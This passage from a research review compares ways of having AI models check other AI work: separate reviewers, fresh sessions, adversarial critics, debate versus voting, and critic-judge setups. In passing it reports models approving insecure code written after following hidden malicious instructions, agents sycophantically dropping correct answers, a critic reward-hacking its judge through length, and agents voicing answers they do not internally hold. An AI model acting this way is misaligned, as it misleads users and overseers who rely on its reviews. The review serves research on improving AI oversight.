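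### What happened to supervised agents

Andrade and colleagues also had the reviewers supervise agents, to see whether the reviewers' objections led to better work. On VisualWebArena, the reviewer checked each task when the agent declared it finished. If the reviewer objected, it explained why and the agent could continue working.

The agent completed 45% of tasks without supervision, 46% with an ordinary reviewer and 54% with a two-step reviewer. The ordinary reviewer increased the amount of text the models had to process by half, for almost no benefit. The two-step reviewer increased it to 2.2 times the original. On OSWorld, the completion rates were 22%, 24% and 27%, in the same order.

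False objections did little damage on VisualWebArena because the agent usually recovered. The two-step reviewer wrongly rejected 7.4% of the tasks, but the agent still succeeded on most of them. Only 0.8% of all tasks changed from success to failure, while 10% changed from failure to success. In one harmful case, the customer would have accepted an item from either of two states, but the reviewer required the cheapest across both, and the agent ran out of steps trying to compare the two. Such demands might do more harm when an agent can't undo its actions or when each extra step costs money.

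The researchers also tried the method on a simulated robot arm that had to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it. The arm completed the task in 24% of attempts without a reviewer, 16% with an ordinary reviewer and 32% with a two-step reviewer. There were only 50 attempts in each condition, so these differences could be due to chance.

Human reviewers could use this method by listing what a good report must contain before they open the draft. Unlike Fogliato's radiologists, they would commit to a standard rather than a verdict, so they might find it easier to change their minds. Andrade and colleagues tested only models, so it is not yet known whether people would benefit as much.

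### Asking before giving one's own view

The simplest way to use order as a safeguard is to ask a chatbot a question before telling it which answer one prefers. A manager who thinks a price rise caused a fall in sales could write down her explanation, then give the chatbot the sales figures and ask what might explain them, without mentioning her own view. If it also suggests the price rise, it isn't simply repeating what she thinks, although both could still be wrong.

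Tests by Shapira and colleagues showed that some models readily adopt a user's answer, and a model can't adopt an answer it hasn't seen. But users are sometimes right, so withholding their answers deprives the model of some useful corrections. The user then has to choose between their own answer and the model's.

None of the experiments described here tested whether people make fewer mistakes if they ask the model before telling it their own answer. A suitable experiment would have people record their answer privately, then randomly assign them to reveal it to the model either before or after the model answers. It would count how often people abandoned wrong answers and how often they abandoned right ones. The second count matters because the radiologists in Fogliato's study held on to their first answers so firmly that better advice hardly changed them.

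A user can reveal a view without writing "I think". The question "How much did the price rise hurt sales?" assumes that the price rise hurt sales, and an earlier message in the same conversation may also reveal what the user believes. Asking the model to ignore the user's opinion may not help. Andrade's reviewers gained almost nothing from describing what success would look like while the agent's work was in front of them, and a model that can see the user's answer may have the same difficulty setting it aside.

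The manager should also keep the model's first answer, because models sometimes abandon correct answers when a user objects. If the model changes its answer after she shares her theory, she can ask what new evidence justified the change. She should still give it all the relevant facts at the start, including the date of the price rise, and withhold only her conclusion.

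## Does a separate AI reviewer catch errors the author missed?

The two-step method makes a reviewer set a standard before it sees the work. But if the reviewer is the same model as the author, it may set the same mistaken standard. Using a separate reviewer can help, most clearly when it is a different model. Asking the same model to look again often adds little, and two AI reviewers who discuss the work can end up dropping a correct objection.

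### What separation can mean

Suppose an AI assistant has written a report on falling sales. A company could separate the review from the writing in four ways, alone or in combination:

- **New instruction:** the same assistant, in the same conversation, gets the job of finding mistakes.
- **Fresh session:** a new conversation contains the report but not the discussion that led to it.
- **Different model:** another model, perhaps from another developer, reads the report.
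- **Different evidence:** the reviewer can consult something the author didn't write, such as the sales database or, for code, the results of running tests.

*COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing long documents with an AI co-author, in which a separate reviewer works in a fresh session with access to evidence. The reviewer is given only the current document and the user's stated writing goal. It can't see the chat or the log of edits, so arguments that persuaded the co-author earlier don't influence it. It can check claims against the source documents, and it returns a list of strengths, problems and suggested fixes.

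Fourteen graduate students each wrote one blog post with CoWriter and one with a plainer assistant, and they felt more ownership of the CoWriter posts. The plainer assistant lacked both the reviewer and the features that guide the writer through the work, so the study can't show what the reviewer contributed. It also didn't measure how many errors the reviewer caught.

Giving a model a new instruction is the weakest way to separate reviewer from author, but it can change what the model looks for. In *IACDM*, Moreira (2026) gave a model 19 sets of criteria for criticising software designs and applied them to twelve projects. With each set, the model found at least one defect that it found with no other, and the average overlap was only 11%. This suggests that several narrow instructions find a wider range of defects than one broad one. However, defects the model invented would also overlap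 very little, and Moreira ran no project without the method for comparison.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 drafts have a serious flaw, and a reviewer with a 50% catch rate and a 10% false-objection rate approves ten of those 20. Suppose a second reviewer with the same rates reads every draft the first one approved.

| Second reviewer's errors | Flawed drafts that still pass | Sound drafts challenged by either reviewer |
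|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first reviewer's | 5 | 15 |
| The same as the first reviewer's | 10 | 8 |

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second catches half of the ten remaining flaws but also challenges seven more sound drafts. If their errors are wholly shared, the second approves whatever the first approved, and the company gains nothing by paying for it. Most real pairs fall between these cases. For example, a second reviewer that caught one in five of the flaws the first had missed would leave eight of the ten.

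A company choosing a second reviewer needs to know how often it catches errors in flawed drafts that the first reviewer approved. This rate may be far below its catch rate on flawed drafts in general. Similarly, when an author has only one reviewer, that reviewer may catch half of all mistakes but very few of the ones the author tends to make.

Researchers often measure shared errors by giving models the same questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times, pairs each answer from one model with each answer from the other, and calculates:

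shared errors = pairs with the same wrong answer ÷ pairs with at least one wrong answer

If two models were each wrong 20% of the time, independently, both would be wrong in 4% of cases and at least one would be wrong in 36%. They would therefore give the same wrong answer in at most 11% of the cases where at least one was wrong (4/36), and in fewer if their wrong answers sometimes differed. A much higher figure means that the models tend to be wrong on the same cases.

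AI models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some of that shortfall may come from weaker models outvoting the best one. Even so, a company that treated agreement among all 15 as confirmation would often have accepted an error the models shared.

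Using models from two different developers doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the two models. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch those that remain.

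### Does a fresh session help?

A model may review its own work more strictly in a new conversation than in the one where it wrote the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate pieces of work such as code changes. The same work appeared either in a message from the user, at the start of a new conversation, or in the model's own earlier output.

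Models often gave the same work a better rating when it appeared as their own output. The effect was strongest when the model had actually just written the work, and it was larger for incorrect code than for correct code. In a fresh conversation, models rated a randomly chosen working code change above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated its work in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after following malicious instructions hidden in the files.

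Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself, so the bias seems to depend on the structure of the conversation and not on the label. A user can avoid it by pasting the work into a new chat. Khullar and colleagues also found much less bias on a fixed set of examples written by others, so developers who test a self-reviewer on such a set will overestimate how well it works.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared fresh and same-session reviews directly, with weaker results. He planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The F1 score in the table combines the catch rate with the share of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error.

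| Review | Planted errors caught | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27% | 32% | 29% |
| Fresh session, work and original prompt | 22% | 27% | 24% |
| Same session, once | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Same session, twice | 23% | 21% | 22% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the old session, but not significantly better than a single review there. Song's first version had claimed a significant advantage over the single review, but he withdrew that claim after finding that he couldn't verify the records of one of the same-session runs and that the fresh session had come first in only one of three runs.

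The fresh session may have helped so little because the errors were planted. The model hadn't made them, so it had no earlier reasoning in their favour, and Khullar and colleagues found that the bias mostly disappears for work the model didn't produce. For the same reason, planted errors can't show whether a model overlooks its own characteristic mistakes in a fresh session. A fresh session removes the conversation that led to a mistake, but the model still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

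### Does a different model help?

Several studies have found that models prefer their own answers, but this could be harmless, since a good model's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard to judge. Researchers should therefore check whether it chooses an equally capable model's wrong answers just as often.

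*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had each model rank a set of answers to medical questions. To control for differences in quality, it compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank other models gave that same answer. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than the others did. The models did not know who had written each answer, and telling them slightly reduced the bias. The preference seems to be for a familiar kind of answer, so removing names from documents is a poor safeguard. Research summarised in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found a similar preference for answers from the same family of models, so a larger model from the same developer may be only a partly separate reviewer.

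Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how this affects the checking of work. They used 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Models checked their own answers, answers from their own family, and answers from other families. The researchers measured the benefit as:

gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

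The reviewer in the 100-draft example approves 82 drafts, of which 72 (88%) are sound. Without the reviewer, 80% would be sound, so the gain is eight percentage points.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked models from other families. Gains were also smaller when the author's and reviewer's answers were more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to approve their own wrong answers and those of models in the same family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. One possible reason is that newer models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from one recent family, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

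This measure leaves out false objections, because it assumes that the author can freely replace a rejected answer. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, counted both missed errors and false objections. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and three reviewers checked the same solutions. The model could revise a solution once after an objection.

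| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-objection rate | Correct objections | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | n/a | 52% |
| Same model as the author | 85% | 35% | 41 of 59 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another family | 56% | 2% | 27 of 28 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model | 4% | 0% | 2 of 2 | 52% |

When the model reviewed its own work, it caught the most errors but also rejected a third of its correct solutions. A model that prefers its own answers when ranking several isn't necessarily lenient when it checks just one. The reviewer from another model family objected less than half as often, and its objections were almost always right. The improvement in final accuracy was statistically significant only with that reviewer, but the difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers could still be due to chance (p = 0.24).

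In Tanveer's experiment, gpt-oss-20b may have been a better reviewer because it was better at checking mathematics, rather than because it came from another family. It was the only capable outside reviewer, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The weakest reviewer also came from another family and was useless. A company should therefore look for a reviewer that is both different from the author and competent at the task.

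### A critic for the reviewer

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tried to improve the review without changing the model. All their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so only their instructions and what they could see set them apart. The researchers started with a model that wrote code without review and added safeguards one at a time:

1. In self-review, the author criticises its own code and revises it.
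2. With a single reviewer, a separate agent reviews the code and the author revises it once.
3. With two reviewers, both work independently and the author revises once, using both reviews.
4. In a five-agent system called MARS, three reviewers work independently and a fourth agent weighs their evidence. If that agent rejects the code, the author revises it, for up to two rounds.
5. In Adversarial Review, a critic checks the reviewer's work before the author sees it.

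Adversarial Review has two loops. In the inner loop, nobody may change the code. The reviewer lists the bugs it sees, and the critic judges whether each one is real and whether the reviewer missed any. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer revises its review, and they continue until they agree or have completed five rounds.

The outer loop then accepts the code if the critic agreed with the reviewer immediately and neither found a flaw. Otherwise, the author receives the agreed review and edits the code, and the inner loop starts again on the new version. The code stays fixed during the discussion, so the agents can't start rewriting it before they agree on what is wrong.

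The researchers tested all these arrangements on 105 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, 57 of them rated hard. They used hidden tests to check whether the final program worked.

| Arrangement | Agents | All tasks passed | Hard tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Self-review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
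| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

(The paper's text once gives 85% for MARS, but 82% fits the differences it reports between the methods.)

Ordinary review by a second copy of the same model made no visible difference here. With 105 tasks, a pass rate of 77% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so a small benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed, but a big improvement would have been visible.

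Adversarial Review solved ten more tasks than the model did without review. If the two had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about 20 percentage points. They were tested on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive, but Qiu and Gill give only the totals. If Adversarial Review gained ten tasks and lost none, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002). If it gained 16 and lost six, the p-value would be about 0.05. Its five-task lead over MARS would not be significant at the usual threshold even if it solved every task that MARS solved.

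Some of the higher pass rate may also have come from extra revisions rather than from the critic. With one or two reviewers, the author could revise only once, whereas MARS allowed up to two rounds and Adversarial Review could send the code back repeatedly. A fairer test would let a single reviewer send the code back repeatedly too.

### How two agents agreed on the wrong answer

The same design did badly when Qiu and Gill tested the reviews themselves. They used 100 real proposals to change software, known as pull requests, on which human reviewers had already commented. Another model, GPT-5.2, matched the AI's comments to the human ones. The F1 scores, this time on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

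| Review method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Review, revised instructions | 0.533 |
| Two reviewers | 0.503 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Adversarial Review, original instructions | 0.457 |

Qiu and Gill examined individual cases to see why the original version came last. In one, the reviewer listed a real bug along with two or three doubtful ones. The critic accepted all of them and added another speculative bug, and GPT-5.2 judged three of the five resulting comments to be fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The critic gave way when the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code. The final review therefore omitted the bug, although MARS, whose reviewers don't talk to one another, caught it.

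Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning agreement that the evidence doesn't support. It is especially misleading in a review process because two approvals look like independent confirmation. The original instructions encouraged it, since the discussion could end early only when the critic agreed. (Debates between equal agents have a similar problem.)

The researchers kept the same two agents and changed their instructions. The critic had to choose one of three verdicts, each with its own rule for the reviewer:

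- **Agree:** the reviewer keeps every objection as it is.
- **Disagree, with evidence:** the critic cites code that contradicts an objection, and the reviewer revises or drops it.
- **Disagree, with a concern:** the critic has a doubt but no code to prove it. The reviewer must cite code that confirms the bug, or cite code that rules it out and drop the objection.

Suppose the reviewer writes that a function will crash on an empty list. A critic that finds a line handling empty lists can cite it, which removes the objection. If the critic only thinks the crash is unlikely, it can only raise a concern, and the reviewer must then check the code again, however sure either agent sounds.

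This raised the score from last place to first. But the researchers wrote the new instructions after studying failures on this benchmark and then reported results on the same 100 pull requests, so the instructions may fit those cases better than new ones. The lead over two independent reviewers is also only 0.03, with no estimate of sampling error. Human comments are an imperfect standard too, because an AI reviewer loses marks for finding a real bug that the human reviewer missed.

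The new rules also still allow false consensus, because they require evidence or a further check for disagreement but not for agreement. If the reviewer and critic both overlook a bug, the critic can say "agree" and the review ends. This may happen often, since both are copies of the same model. Qiu and Gill could test a version in which the critic must also cite code when it agrees.

### Larger repairs, and the trouble with tests

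Qiu and Gill's largest test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Adversarial Review with its original instructions solved 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for the model without review. Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as much text as the model without review. If their results are treated as separate samples, the 3.6-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so it may be due to chance.

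Two cases show how the critic could help or hurt. In the first, a charting program lost some of its display settings after a reset. The other methods restored the settings afterwards, which failed the tests, while the critic identified the reset itself as the problem. In the second, the reviewer raised the possibility that a user might call a certain function separately. The critic didn't object that this was outside the task, so the author added unnecessary code and broke what should have been a simple solution.

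SWE-bench Verified has serious flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. About 82 of them (59.4%) had a material fault in the tests or the description. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their published solutions from memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

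All three methods were scored on the same faulty tests, so the faults don't explain Adversarial Review's lead. But the lead is only 18 problems, and some of those could come from lucky guesses about what a test required, or from a reviewer that had memorized the published fix.

The audit also shows a risk of using tests as a separate reviewer. Running a program produces evidence that doesn't depend on either model's opinion, which is a good way to avoid shared errors. But a person or a model has to write the tests, and a test that checks for the wrong result will reject correct programs every time. If the author also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both the program and the tests.

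When work can't be tested by running it, a reviewer can look for outside evidence instead. *SCHOLARPEER* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer of scientific papers in which one agent looks for earlier work and another looks for competing methods that the paper fails to mention. An AI judge compared its reviews of about 1,800 conference submissions with those of a single agent that used the same model and search tool, and preferred ScholarPeer's reviews 70% of the time. On technical accuracy, the judge preferred ScholarPeer in 37% of comparisons and the single agent in 36%, and rated the rest as ties. The extra agents seem to have made the reviews more useful, but the comparison gives little sign that they caught more technical errors.

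### People and an AI reviewer together

OpenAI tested a combination of human and AI review with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written. The contractors then rated critiques of those programs, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to produce the kind of critiques the contractors preferred.

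CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, and ordinary ChatGPT also caught more. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each program. On mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. But the models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The researchers could adjust how many points CriticGPT made, and longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false ones, as happens with other reviewers.

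When people worked with CriticGPT, they started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The resulting critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own, and they contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. These results fit how people used the comments. They often deleted some but less often added new ones, so in effect the model found the problems and they filtered out its false objections. People who reviewed the code before seeing the comments might have found more bugs themselves, but the experiment didn't try that order.

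The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person checked the example with the critique, and in 24% of cases decided that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique decided this for only 6% of "flawless" examples. The comparison overstates how much critiques help people see errors, because the 24% comes only from examples CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed bugs that CriticGPT invented. But if the lower ratings were mostly right, CriticGPT was good at finding approved work that deserved a second look.

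CriticGPT relied mainly on specialized training, whereas CoWriter, ScholarPeer and Adversarial Review give general-purpose models a role and rules. The programs under review have also become larger. McAleese and colleagues tested short programs and warned that they had not studied bugs spread across many parts of a program. Qiu and Gill's agents had to find and repair faults in whole software projects, but no people took part in the reviews, so the results can't show whether a person would still filter out false objections at that scale.

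## Does debate between AI agents prevent premature agreement?

In Adversarial Review, a critic dropped a correct objection because the reviewer answered confidently. Equal agents that exchange answers also often abandon correct ones, even though debate is meant to make this less likely by having them compare their reasons before they settle on an answer. Voting on independent answers is usually about as accurate and takes less computation. Debate has done better when one agent criticises another's answer and a judge checks the critic's claims before deciding.

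### Two kinds of debate

In a debate among equals, several agents answer a question independently, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. After a set number of rounds, the group adopts the majority's answer. In a judged debate, the agents argue, and a person or another model picks an answer.

Suppose a company wants to know why its sales fell. It could ask three agents for explanations, let them discuss them, and adopt the explanation that most of the agents end up with. Or it could have one agent argue that a price rise caused the drop and another argue that it didn't, and let a manager decide.

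### How often a right answer gets lost

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measured how often debates waste a right answer that one of the agents already had. They call this disagreement collapse. They take all the questions on which the agents disagreed at the start and at least one of them was right, and calculate:

collapse rate = questions that did not end with every agent right ÷ all such questions

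Suppose two agents debate 100 questions, and on 20 of them one agent starts with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. After the debate, both are right on eight of the 20, both are wrong on seven, and they still disagree on five. The collapse rate counts the 12 questions on which they did not both end up right, so it is 60%. The agents reached a false consensus on only seven of those 12, so the rate overstates premature agreement. When a judge makes the final decision, the rate is how often that decision is wrong.

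The researchers used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, mid-sized open models from 2024 and 2025. Debates lasted five rounds and covered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and the harder MMLU Pro (academic subjects). When there was a judge, it was another copy of Qwen. The table gives accuracy, with collapse rates in brackets.

| Debaters | Best single model | Debate among equals | Debate with a judge |
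|---|---|---|---|
| *CommonsenseQA* | | | |
| Two Qwen | 85.5% | 83.6% (82%) | 86.7% (41%) |
| Two Llama | 85.0% | 83.7% (86%) | 85.3% (41%) |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 85.5% | 81.0% (80%) | 86.5% (36%) |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 85.5% | 85.9% (43%) | 86.7% (59%) |
| *MMLU Pro* | | | |
| Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% (63%) | 71.1% (46%) |
| Two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% (62%) | 65.6% (37%) |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 65.8% (55%) | 72.3% (42%) |
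| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% (27%) | 74.2% (37%) |

Two equal agents did no better than one model in five of the six comparisons, and gained only a tenth of a point in the sixth. Three agents did better, especially on MMLU Pro. Some of that gain may come from majority voting rather than discussion, since two agents that disagree can't form a majority.

Judges helped most when there were two debaters, but they were still wrong 36% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing between the two opening answers at random.

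Yao and colleagues blame premature agreement on sycophancy between agents. They had GPT-5-mini score how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself, and agents with higher scores abandoned right answers more often (a correlation of 0.90). But they had also instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so part of this correlation comes from how the score was defined.

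### Making the agents less agreeable

The researchers then varied how agreeable the agents were, using eight versions of their instructions. They told Level 1 agents, called "troublemakers", to put accuracy first even if that meant disagreeing. They told Level 8 agents, called "peacemakers", to please the other agents even at the cost of accuracy. Despite their name, troublemakers did not have to object, so this experiment tested independence rather than assigned dissent.

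The experiments covered every combination of agreeableness levels, as well as agents with no instructions about agreeableness. Highly agreeable groups generally did worst. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy for two Qwen agents ranged from 82.0%, when both were peacemakers, to 83.9%. For Qwen paired with Llama, it ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, in a debate between Qwen and Llama on MMLU Pro.

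Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, because a group needs some members who will adopt a better answer when they see one. A mixture did best in many of their settings, including debates among one Llama and two Qwen agents. However, the Qwen and Llama pair did best on CommonsenseQA when both were troublemakers. Also, if researchers use the same questions to choose the best of dozens of combinations and to score it, the combination will look better than it is.

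Changing how agreeable the agents were didn't make debate between two Qwen agents more accurate than a single Qwen on CommonsenseQA. The best pair reached 83.9%, compared with 85.5% for the single agent. The judge's agreeableness hardly affected accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which stayed around 86% to 87% whether the judge was told to insist on the right answer or to please the debaters.

### Debate compared with a vote

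A debate uses more computation than a single answer, so it should be compared with other methods that use the same amount. The simplest is to ask a model the same question several times, in separate sessions, and take the most common answer.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared nine versions of a five-agent debate with a vote on the agents' opening answers, taken without discussion. The tests used two small models and seven sets of questions. With the first model, average accuracy was 72% for one agent, 74% for the best version of debate and 77% for the vote. With the second, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. With the first model, the vote and the best version of debate scored about the same on six of the sets, and the vote's lead came entirely from simple arithmetic, where it scored 99% and debate 76%.

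Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. When it hears from the group, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that chose it:

new belief in the right answer = (old weight + agents choosing it) ÷ (old total + all agents heard)

Suppose five agents each give the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so each is 60% confident in the right answer and gives it 60% of the time. On average, an agent will hear three right answers and two wrong ones, counting its own. Each answer adds 1 to the matching weight, so the agent's new confidence in the right answer is (3 + 3) ÷ (5 + 5), which is still 60%. In a particular debate, it might hear five right answers and rise to 80%, or only one and fall to 40%. These changes cancel out on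 average, which makes the process a martingale.

Voting, in contrast, works better when agents make independent errors. If five such agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Discussion makes agents' answers more alike without making the average agent more accurate, so a later vote improves accuracy less.

Under the model's assumptions, agents count answers without weighing reasons. If a good argument persuades more agents than a bad one, debate can outperform a vote. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving right answers more influence during the discussion.

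*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of debate and voting when both use the same number of answers. It covers 23 open models, most of them small. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the study compared each debate with a vote on nine independent answers from the same model. Across four sets of questions, average accuracy was 80.4% for one agent, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for the vote. The only significant difference between debate and the vote was on CommonsenseQA, where the vote scored 2.3 points higher. Debate also took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as much text, because the agents kept rereading one another's answers.

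Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams that combined different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed level. Yao and colleagues found that agents echoed one another more in later rounds, and recommended stopping after two or three rounds.

When Ferreira and colleagues gave agents unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and chose the most varied trio for each model, average accuracy fell to 81.9%. Trios with nearly identical personas did even worse, so the harm seems to come from playing a character at all. The personas were styles of thinking, and none was specifically a devil's advocate, but the result is a reason to compare any agent assigned to dissent with one that has no role.

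When most of the agents started out wrong, teams of different models overturned that majority 64% of the time, compared with 43% for teams of copies of one model. But voting on nine independent answers from the same mixed teams was about one point more accurate than debate, perhaps because a majority of nine answers is more reliable than a majority of three.

A single agent that rechecks its own answer may use even less text. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate among copies of a small model used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as this kind of self-correction, with equal or lower accuracy.

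Debate outperforms voting or self-criticism in some comparisons. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o inferred unstated product details correctly 87.9% of the time with debate and 86.7% with voting. Both methods used ten calls to the model, but debaters read more text per call. *RedDebate* (2025) found that debate made answers to risky requests safer than self-criticism did, even when both produced the same amount of text. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) beat a nine-answer vote with a modified debate that draws on past cases and estimates of confidence. But the cases that matter most to organisations worried about agreement bias are those where most agents start with the same mistake. When most agents began with the same misconception about economics, all three kinds of debate that *Remember and Reweight* tested were right less than 10% of the time.

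### Agreement on the surface

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may not have been persuaded. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) gave agents questions with a hidden step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. An agent has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the discussion mentions. The researchers then had the other agents unanimously give a different answer.

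When an agent gave in and stated the majority's answer, the researchers could often still detect the original country in its internal activity. They found this in all four models they tested, even after hiding the agent's earlier answer from it. An agent can therefore work out the basis for one answer while stating another, and a unanimous group may contain information that its members have stopped reporting. Keeping each agent's first answer would preserve some of that information.

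In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied how the majority influences judges on panels of AI models. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each read a debate about a scientific or technical claim and gave a verdict before they discussed it. To create disagreement, the researchers had instructed some judges to hold a true background belief about the topic and others a false one.

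Judges in the minority changed their verdict 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% for the minority and 5% for the majority, and discussion reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. Accuracy started low because of the false beliefs, but the drop suggests a risk for any system that holds work back until every agent approves it.

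The pressure to agree didn't favour correct answers. In panels that did not have to agree, minority judges with a true background belief gave up a correct answer 26% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted the correct answer only 18% of the time. In panels that combined different models, the rates were 19% and 26%, but this reversal was statistically clear only in panels of seven. Discussion also raised the accuracy of those seven-judge mixed panels from 58% to 64%. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) likewise reports that a group can entrench a bias its members share, and that mixing different agents makes this less likely.

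### One critic in front of a judge

Stronger models have produced better results in a simpler kind of debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one agent proposes a solution and a critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees. Unlike a devil's advocate, the critic can agree. Both argue for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the judge hears only the proposer defending its own solution.

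The researchers tested five debater-judge pairs on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Debate helped in three of them, including the two with the most advanced models (Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash). In those three pairs, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often while rejecting correct ones at roughly the same rate. Few of the safeguards described so far have raised the catch rate with little change in the false-objection rate.

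Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also did less checking of their own when they had a critic. In one pair, judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking in 67% to 82% of the sampled cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. Instead, they mostly summarised the critic's claims. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't tell which of these problems mattered more, or whether both simply reflect weaker models.

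The exchange after the critic's opening statement had almost no effect on the verdicts. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. The useful part of the debate was therefore a single independent review. Judges who heard the critic were also about as accurate as the critic alone, so an organisation might get equally accurate decisions by letting the critic decide, unless it has other reasons to keep the judge.

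A critic can also learn to win without being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. When the researchers limited critiques to 150 words, the judge stayed accurate for much longer than in training without a critic. The limit makes critiques somewhat less clear, but it is easy to copy in a review process that involves no training.

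### Can debate help a person reject a wrong answer?

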